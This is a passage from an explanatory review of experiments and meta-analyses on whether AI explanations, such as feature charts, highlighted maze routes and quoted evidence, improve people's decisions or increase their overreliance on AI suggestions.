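The same doubt applies to one of the better results for explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), an earlier paper by Buçinca, Gajos and two others, people judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's suggestion, and 74% with both the suggestion and an explanation. Explanations also raised the average trust rating from 3.17 to 3.56. By the formula,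 an increase in blind copying from 76% to 97% of cases would produce the same six-point gain. The gain is real and an employer might welcome it, but it isn't evidence that anyone checked the reasons.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Each condition had around 100 participants. Those with AI help immediately saw its suggestion and its confidence as a percentage. All workers learned after each answer whether it was correct. For the reviews, workers earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by simply copying the AI, because it was right on only 84% of them.

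One group got only the suggestion and the confidence figure. Other groups also got one of these explanations:

- **Reasons for the AI's answer.** For reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight.
- **Reasons for the two likeliest answers.** A second colour marked the words that counted against the AI's choice.
- **Adaptive reasons.** The screen showed reasons for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for both answers when it was low.

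Another version of the adaptive display for reviews used phrases that one researcher picked by hand. For the LSAT, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers used only short written arguments, which they composed themselves or adapted from a test-preparation book.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that were wrong | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 7 of 20 |
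| Accuracy of the AI | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Accuracy of unaided people in the pilot study | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Relative gain from suggestion and confidence over unaided people | about 9% (from 82% to 89%) | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Effect of adding reasons for the AI's answer | 89% to 88% (p = .24) | not significant (p = .22) | not significant (p = .64) |
| Effect of those reasons on accuracy when the AI was wrong | lower | 5% higher | lower |

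On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's suggestion and confidence did better than people or the AI alone. None of the explanations significantly improved their performance further, including the hand-picked ones, although people rated those as more useful.

Total accuracy stayed about the same, but reasons for the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, and on beer reviews and LSAT questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. For the reviews, which have only two possible labels, this means more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues predict this pattern. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on total accuracy, because Bansal and colleagues didn't report significance tests for results split by whether the AI was right, and the AI was wrong on only eight beer reviews and seven LSAT questions.

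Book reviews showed the opposite pattern, probably because most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Workers saw it fail on obvious cases and stopped following its advice. In a sample of their written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One gave up on its advice after two wrong answers, while a worker judging beer reviews followed every suggestion after making several mistakes alone.

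Both of these workers had adopted a general rule about the AI. Another worker wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it" (Marvin was the AI's name). About 42% of the people shown explanations mentioned using them, often to read faster, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

The adaptive display was meant to make people more careful where the AI was likely to be wrong. In each set of reviews, the 25 on which the AI was least confident included seven of its eight mistakes. People who saw reasons for both answers agreed with the AI less often on uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. The AI was right on the other 18 of those 25 reviews, so people who doubted all 25 suggestions equally would reject more correct suggestions than incorrect ones.

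### Trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) proposed that an explanation can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion in two ways, by making the AI seem more competent and by making them feel that the AI is responsible for the result. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the suggestion came with a SHAP explanation. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some inputs until it was right only half the time.

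Participants made an average of 1.0 harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong suggestion, and 0.6 helpful ones, from a wrong answer to a right suggestion. After the last car, they rated how transparent and competent they found the AI, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which splits the link between a cause and an outcome into an indirect path through a third factor and a direct path. The numbers are in standard deviations, so 0.2 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the first measure tends to be 0.2 standard deviations higher on the second. The size of an indirect path is the product of its two steps.

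| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Size |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, as the error-checking argument predicts. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Overall, those who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. Neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted helpful switches.

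Opposing effects like these could explain why many experiments find little difference. Suppose a chart helps an officer catch three wrong suggestions, but also makes them comfortable enough to accept three others that they would otherwise have caught. The chart has changed six decisions, but the total number of errors is the same. If the officer accepts five others instead of three, the chart does net harm even though it helps with checking.

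Mediation analysis can show that the data fit such a causal account, but it can't prove it. The experiment randomized who saw the SHAP explanation, but not who found the AI transparent or trusted it. Someone who likes new technology might rate the AI highly and also follow it more, without either causing the other. Following the AI could also have affected the ratings, since participants gave them after the task. For example, one question on responsibility asked whether the AI should get credit for most of what was accomplished, and a person who had often switched to its answers would have good reason to agree.

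Seeing the explanation was much more weakly correlated with the outcomes than the table might suggest, at 0.105 with harmful switches, 0.097 with trust and 0.100 with responsibility. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.105 about one time in seven. The experiment gives fair evidence that trust and a sense that the AI is responsible go together with overreliance, but little evidence that adding the explanation increased any of them. A better test would vary responsibility directly, for instance by telling a random half of the participants that they alone would be held responsible for each decision. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure System 1 or System 2 thinking, and use the theory only to interpret their results.

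Trust also seems to affect where people look for reasons. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people tended to use the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and the underlying evidence if they trusted it less. The correlation between trust and use of explanations was weak (0.26).

### Explanations with nothing in them

If simply having an explanation raises trust, one that gives no information should raise it as much as a real one. The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when she added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when she added "because I have to make copies", which gives no information. Researchers call uninformative reasons like this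 placebic, after the placebo pill.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of explanations with a mock diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, ten per group, chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody chose the salad when the app gave no explanation. Four out of ten chose it with a real explanation, and four out of ten with a placebic one, where the stated reason was that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. Trust ratings were also similar for real and placebic explanations, and mostly higher than with none.

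With only ten people in each group, a difference between zero and four could easily be due to chance. The placebic text also had some content. It included a claim that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and the four people who followed the recommendation said they wanted the best result for the mother.

In a larger experiment, empty explanations slightly raised trust but not deference. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them an AI's guesses, half of which were wrong. Half the participants also saw plausible explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. These participants reported slightly more trust in the AI, though only 31 people answered the questions about trust. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched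 to its answer about 8% of the time, no more often than the others. Both groups may have been reluctant to switch because they had already committed to an answer.

*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test of whether an explanation's content matters. Three hundred people rated how true ten health statements were, saw an AI's verdict on each and rated them again. Half the verdicts were wrong. Verdicts came with no explanation, a plausible one or an implausible one, such as a remark about cats when the statement was about humans. Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people moved their ratings towards the AI's verdict when it had no explanation, 60% when it had an implausible one and 69% when it had a plausible one.

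So a bad explanation was no better than none, and the AI's suggestion influenced people more than anything shown with it. Weak explanations can even make people underestimate a system's accuracy, as *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found when an image classifier's explanations made little sense to participants.

These results are evidence against the claim that an explanation raises trust regardless of its content. People do notice the content, at least when it is absurd. But the results are compatible with a weaker claim, that any explanation that sounds reasonable persuades people, whether or not the suggestion is right. In the health experiment, the AI was wrong about five statements, three of which most people had judged correctly before seeing its verdicts. Sergeeva and colleagues found that plausible explanations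 led the majority to the wrong answer on all three, while verdicts without explanations did so on none. Even the weaker claim is a concern for loan decisions, because the bars can look just as reasonable when the suggestion is wrong.

### When it makes sense to defer

Deferring to an AI that is usually right can be a good policy. In the invented loan example, the AI is right on 75 cases out of 100 and officers working alone are right on 70. They disagree on 35 cases, and the AI is right on 20 of those. An officer who can't tell which 20 those are does slightly better by always deferring. Suppose instead that the AI were right on 90 cases, and officers were as accurate as before both on the cases it gets right and on the cases it gets wrong. They would then disagree on 30 cases, and overruling the AI would be a mistake in 24 of them.

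Buçinca and colleagues accept that rules of thumb mostly work well. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people must sometimes trust an AI because it represents its knowledge too differently for anyone to explain that knowledge to them. But it also calls trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because trust doesn't let people connect new knowledge to what they already understand, and warns that spurious explanations can create unearned trust in the AI.

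This reply justifies following the AI as often as its track record warrants, but a chart is a reason to follow it more often only if it helps to separate right suggestions from wrong ones. An uninformative chart could still improve decisions if officers had been following the AI too rarely. By the copying formula, following the AI more often helps when the AI is better than the person, makes no difference when they are equal, and harms when the AI is worse.

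To defer sensibly, people also need to know how often the AI is right. Bansal and colleagues marked every answer, and workers on the book-review task used that feedback to rely on the AI less. A loan officer may wait months to find out that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. With so little feedback, the officer's opinion of the AI may depend much more on how convincing the screen looks.

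## The case that it depends on how easily the suggestion can be checked

An officer who accepts suggestions without checking them may have better uses for the time, since checking takes effort, most suggestions are right, and a check can miss an error anyway. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh these factors, mostly without noticing, and check when it seems worth the effort. They agree with Buçinca and colleagues that people avoid hard thinking, but deny that this makes overreliance inevitable. They expect an explanation to reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier, because more people would check, and to change little if it is as hard to work through as the case itself.

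### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues make the argument in words, but a simple version fits on one line. It pays to check a suggestion if

(chance the AI is wrong) × (chance of catching the error) × (value of catching it) > effort of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a person who checks its suggestions would catch 60% of its errors, and each correct answer earns 10 cents. Checking a suggestion then earns the person 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 cents on average, so it is worthwhile only if they value the effort at less than that. Vasconcelos and colleagues mostly paid their participants $12 an hour, which works out to 1.2 cents for every 3.6 seconds.

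An explanation could change any of the terms. It could reduce the effort of checking, for instance by marking where a mistake would be. It could also raise the chance of catching an error. If that chance rose from 60% to 90%, the check would be worth 1.8 cents.

An explanation could also change how likely an error seems. If the AI gives an odd reason and the person puts the chance of an error at 50%, a check looks worth 3 cents. If the reason sounds convincing and the person's estimate drops to 5%, a check looks worth only 0.3 cents. A persuasive explanation can therefore discourage checking even when the suggestion is wrong, which is the concern behind the deference argument.

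The value of catching an error depends mainly on the stakes, which an explanation doesn't affect. But when there are many possible answers, a person who catches an error earns the reward only if they also find the right answer. If they do that for half of the errors they catch, a check is worth 0.6 cents, and an explanation that also points towards the right answer would restore some of the lost value.

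The one-line calculation leaves out false alarms, where checking leads someone to reject a correct suggestion. If this happens with 5% of correct suggestions, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.4 cents, and the check is worth 0.8 cents instead of 1.2. At 15%, the loss is 1.2 cents and checking isn't worth any effort.

The same reasoning suggests that explanations should matter more on hard tasks. In an easy case, a person can check the answer at a glance even without an explanation. In a hard case, checking might take 6 cents' worth of effort without an explanation and 1 cent's worth with one. The explanation changes whether checking is worth the effort only in the hard case.

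### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 online workers, who had to pick the true exit of each maze from four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, about as often as people working alone (83.5% in pilot tests). Some participants also saw a highlighted route from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

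The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. After a training phase, participants got no feedback on their answers. Four of the experiments measured overreliance.

| What the experiment varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone, or with a highlighted route | 340 | Less overreliance with the route on hard mazes, no clear difference on easy or medium ones |
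| Highlighted route, or the same route in words ("left, up, right...") | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Less overreliance with the highlighted route on medium and hard mazes |
| How obvious the route made the AI's mistake (hard mazes) | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance at all when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze (hard mazes) | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |

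Most of this fits the cost-benefit account. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones, as expected if people check less when checking is harder. Written directions were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them square by square is tedious. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted route to reduce overreliance on medium mazes too, but it did not.

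The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people choose how much to check. With the chances from the earlier example, the larger bonus raises the value of a check from 0.12 cents to 6 cents, without making the mazes easier or the routes clearer. The blue-route result is much less secure, because only 15 people saw that version and the experiment was exploratory.

In the fifth experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the suggestion and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. The lower payment moved up or down after each choice until it settled. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They gave up more for the explanations that saved them more work, although the sums were tiny (100 credits were worth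 10 cents at most).

Mazes suit this theory unusually well. Each had a definite answer, a legal route proved the answer right, and every wrong route contained a visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP gives only a rough idea of what drove an AI's output and doesn't necessarily show whether the output is correct.

Effort is also hard to measure outside maze tasks, which makes the theory easy to apply after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were too easy to judge without help and the written arguments on law-school questions were too hard to follow. They may be right, but without a separate measure of effort, one of these two reasons could explain almost any null result.

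### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful for decisions only to the extent that they let a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. It defines success as complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Solving a large maze takes a long search, but checking a route that someone has already drawn is quick. Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest, a route to the AI's chosen exit isn't enough to check the answer, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld expect that showing only that route wouldn't help much, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would.

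The format of an explanation matters less than what a person can conclude from it. If an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, the reader can verify the answer in seconds. In another example, an AI wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the opening lines, which praise the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to find the mistake, and could have done so without the highlights.

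Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people who had the AI's suggestion and an explanation did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the suggestion and its confidence. In the other five, explanations led people to outperform both, and these were the only results for which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the suggestion. One of the five was the maze task, the other four used written reasons, and none used feature weights.

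The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had been published, so it isn't an independent test. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation that raises people's accuracy from 70% to 75% still fails to meet it if the AI alone gets 80%.

A list of feature weights usually doesn't let anyone verify the suggestion. The loan officer can confirm little more than the debt figure. Suppose one in ten of the AI's errors comes from a wrong debt figure, and the officer always spots those and no others. With the same 20% error rate and 10-cent reward as before, using the chart is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2 cents.

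Fok and Weld give two reasons why such charts seldom expose errors usefully. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the chart looks fine. It can also be right for a bad reason, and an officer who sees that the model counted the day the application arrived might reject a correct suggestion. Even an officer who avoids that mistake has to assess the application from scratch, so the chart hasn't saved any time.

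Some feature-based explanations come closer to letting people verify the AI's suggestion. In the Siemens factory, for example, workers could check the heatmap against a picture of a faultless board. Workers who had the heatmap achieved slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone.

Fok and Weld also think that an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful to what the AI did. A legal route through the maze proves the answer whether or not the AI found the exit that way. In the error-checking argument, by contrast, a misleading account of the model's reasons is a serious flaw. Faithfulness matters more to someone debugging the model or learning over time where it goes wrong.

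Loans raise a further difficulty because the outcome depends partly on what happens after the decision. If two applicants look identical and only one defaults, the usual definition counts approving that one as overreliance, although the officer couldn't tell them apart. Fok and Weld would judge the officer's strategy instead. They define following the AI as appropriate when it is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person can know at the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time should therefore accept the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and doing so is appropriate even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

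### Information the person isn't already using

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from what an explanation can add to the information that a person already has. Software computes the bars on the loan screen from the application and the model's output. An ideal reasoner who had both of these, and who knew exactly how they relate to repayment, would learn nothing more from the bars. In symbols,

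R(features, suggestion, explanation) = R(features, suggestion)

where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve with that information. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information can't make it more useful to an ideal reasoner.

Real officers don't extract everything from an application, so an explanation can still help them. But it can do so only by bringing out something that they weren't already using, and this puts a ceiling on the benefit. Say an ideal reasoner would get 85 out of 100 loans right from the applications, and officers who see the AI's suggestion get 82 right. Then no chart can add more than three correct decisions on average, however well someone designs it. (The ceiling is higher if officers know relevant facts that aren't in the application.)

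Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already reflected, with one exception among the book reviews. The measured effects were correspondingly small, from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, people had far more room to improve, and LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13).

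However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights can't bring out useful information except by luck, so much of the gain from both kinds of highlight may have come from people copying the AI more often. An explanation can help only if there is room for improvement, but an improvement doesn't prove that people used the information in the explanation.

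Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that an explanation must allow verification to be useful. They argue that a display revealing little about the right answer can still help by indicating that the AI is unreliable, which leads people to rely on their own knowledge. The objection is fair, though the two arguments are mostly compatible. A highlighted route through a maze would also be no help to an ideal reasoner, who would have solved the maze already, but it helps ordinary people by sparing them the search. Verification therefore seems to be one especially good way, among others, to help people use information they already have.

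### A version of SHAP that allows for what people know

Hullman's group also turned the idea into a feature-based explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it ILIV-SHAP, after "instance-level agent-complementary information value", in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. It divides among the features the improvement that the AI's prediction could bring to people's own answers, whereas ordinary SHAP divides the change in the AI's score.

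To calculate it, the designer first collects unaided answers from people on the same kind of case and estimates how good a decision an ideal reasoner could make from those answers alone. The designer then estimates how much better the decision would be if the reasoner also knew what the AI would predict from some of the features. This improvement replaces the score v(S) in the Shapley formula, and the averaging over orders is unchanged.

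When an AI predicts house prices, for example, floor area might have the longest SHAP bar because it moves the prediction the most. But if people already account for floor area in their guesses, its ILIV-SHAP value will be small, and a feature they tend to ignore may have the largest value.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested this with 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants saw six features of each house. The researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values. One AI used all six features, so its predictions included information that participants couldn't easily work out themselves. The other used only the four that participants understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data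 to make the two AIs about equally accurate.

Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that had high ILIV-SHAP values. The table shows how far people's average error fell between their first and second guesses, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
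| AI using all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI using the four plain features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Ordinary SHAP added nothing with either AI. With the six-feature AI, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by about one point more than people who saw only the prediction (p = .010), as the researchers had expected. With the four-feature AI, they reduced it by about one point less. Averaged over the two AIs, the highlights made almost no difference.

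The method therefore seems to help when the AI has something to add, which a designer would need to establish first. The researchers also created the gap in people's knowledge by hiding what two features meant, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Participants guessed before they saw anything from the AI, so the result may not hold when the AI's output is shown immediately.

### Showing evidence instead of the AI's reasons

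If easy checking matters most, a designer could leave out the AI's reasons and show people what they need to check the answer. Researchers have tried this with quotations, source documents and shortlists of possible answers. These don't show which parts of the input led to the AI's suggestion, so they aren't feature-based explanations. They are a useful comparison, but a good result for quotations doesn't show that bar charts of feature importance would also help.

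In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output, and one group worked without help. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

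Workers who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers (p = .009). When the AI was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of harm. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts judged about 85% correctly when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

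The workers who saw only evidence had no AI verdict to copy. The experiment is good support for withholding the AI's answer on difficult cases, but it does not show whether evidence protects people who also see a suggestion.

The benefit also disappeared as workers gained experience. By a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy overall. This fits the information argument, since practised workers had probably learned to find much of the evidence themselves.

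*Show me the evidence* is closer to immediate display. Its 208 participants saw the AI's verdict on each claim and could open two source documents on the same screen. In earlier studies of AI answers with links, 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links, but here 64% opened both documents for every claim. Making the documents easier to reach may well have caused the increase, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

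Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation made no significant difference to this, but it did make people less likely to open every document. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much having them improved decisions.

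Partial assistance gives people a starting point and leaves more of the work to them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the others.

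The two answers helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving readers of a long text one specific idea to look for. On tedious questions, people used a wrong answer as a shortcut instead of checking it. They also tended to favour the first answer even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues tried another design in which the model split each question into smaller ones and gave a person those for which its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight datasets. The design made no difference on tasks that involved spotting deception, including conversations in which an AI might have a hidden agenda. The model had split those conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and created no subtask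 for checking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

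## Whether explanations add accuracy beyond the suggestion itself

The three arguments lead to different predictions about accuracy. If people use explanations to catch the AI's errors, they should decide better with an explanation than with the suggestion alone. If they mostly defer to the AI, explanations should raise accuracy only where the AI is better than they are. If the effort of checking matters most, explanations should help with tasks like the mazes, but a chart of loan features should help little.

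Comparing decisions made with explained AI suggestions to decisions made without AI can't test these predictions, because the difference includes the benefit of the suggestion itself. In the earlier experiment on the fat content of meals, this comparison would have shown a gain of 28 points, but 22 of them came from the suggestion.

### The average effect

Haag made both comparisons in a meta-analysis that combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition could affect their results in the next.

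A five-point gain can be large on one task and ordinary on another, so Haag converted each result into a standardized mean difference. This is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If one group averages 75%, the other 74%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the difference is 0.1. The pooled figure averages these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

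| Comparison | Standardized difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained AI and suggestion only** | **0.09** | **0.01 to 0.16** |
| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | (p = .02) |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
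| Explanations by similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison with no support involved 4,589 participants, and the comparison with showing only the suggestion involved 7,706. The rows below the bold one break down the second comparison. Most of the benefit of explained AI evidently comes from the suggestion. The exact share is uncertain because the two averages come from different sets of experiments, so one can't simply subtract 0.09 from 0.52.

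Risk of bias means the risk that a study's design or reporting distorted its result. For example, some studies didn't describe how they assigned people to groups, and some excluded participants afterwards. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. The estimated benefit of explanations was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, and the estimates differed significantly between the three ratings (p = .02). Without the four high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15), so the remaining studies are consistent with a small benefit or none.

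A few unusual results account for much of the disagreement between experiments. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons, the average hardly changed (0.10), but the share of variation that chance couldn't explain fell from 50% to 15%. So most experiments found a similar difference, close to zero.

Feature-based explanations did slightly better than average, but the differences between explanation types could easily be due to chance (p = .49). So there is no good evidence that a feature chart works better than similar past cases or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the AI's answer.

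### What 0.09 means in correct decisions

Converting 0.09 into percentage points requires knowing how much individual scores vary. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an experiment with 110 people, accuracy after AI advice had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) lists groups with standard deviations from about 5 to 15 points.

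If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6 points. A loan officer would judge about one more application correctly in every 110. The estimate from low-risk studies would be a gain of half a point, while the advantage of AI suggestions with explanations over no support would be 5.2 points.

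If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the explanation group will score higher than a random person from the suggestion-only group about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. Someone from the explanation group will score higher than someone who had no support 64% of the time.

A lender that decides 10,000 applications a year might still want 90 more correct decisions, since a chart costs little to add. But officers could produce the same gain by following the AI more often, without catching any errors. By the copying formula, if the AI is right 10 percentage points more often than the officer, blindly following it in nine more cases out of 100 adds 0.9 points. Officers can also accept more of the AI's errors while average accuracy stays the same.

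### Why other averages look different

Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had no effect beyond the suggestion, which seems to contradict Haag. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, also found that explanations made no significant difference. Although the conclusions differ, the studies' figures are close.

| | Haag | Schemmer and colleagues | Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) |
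|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 27 | 9 | 74 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.52 (explained AI) | 0.59 (explained AI) | 0.64 (with or without explanations) |
| Explained AI, compared with suggestion only | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | not calculated |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people and AI | not calculated | not calculated | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

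Schemmer and colleagues had only 11 comparisons with showing the suggestion alone, covering 999 observations. Their estimate is almost the same as Haag's, but the interval is three times as wide, and zero is well within it. They calculated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that range runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven.

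Only four of those 11 comparisons tested a feature-based explanation. The others tested rules, examples or the AI's confidence. The four differences were −0.49, −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01. The −0.49 came from groups of nine people, so it is weak evidence by itself, but none of the four points to a benefit.

Schemmer and colleagues and Haag also treated confidence figures differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as a form of explanation. Bansal and colleagues had shown the AI's confidence to everyone who got a suggestion, so by this definition their experiments had no suggestion-only group and could be included only in the comparison with unaided people. Haag allowed the suggestion-only group to see a confidence figure. In such studies, people can already use that figure to judge when to be careful, so the explanation has to help them beyond that.

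Schemmer and colleagues also found that, compared with no support, AI with explanations helped people much more with text (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01), which are closer to a loan application. However, six of the eight comparisons on tables came from one article about predicting how criminal defendants would behave, which is hard for anyone.

In a broader analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, including some on creative work such as writing. They checked whether effects were larger in experiments with explanations than in those without. This comparison is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI. For instance, if researchers tend to add explanations on hard tasks, the difficulty could hide a benefit. Vaccaro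 and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on studying explanations, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this comparison.

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" reports an average effect of −0.23, which means that people with AI help did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. It doesn't mean that explanations did harm. Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. In one experiment the paper discusses, people were right on 81% of bird photographs and the AI on 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%.

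Pooled figures also depend on how long each test was. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on 15. If everyone's true accuracy is 70%, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on a 15-image test and 2 on a 500-image test. A one-point gain would then be a standardized difference of 0.08 on the short test and 0.5 on the long one, so standardized differences are only roughly comparable across experiments.

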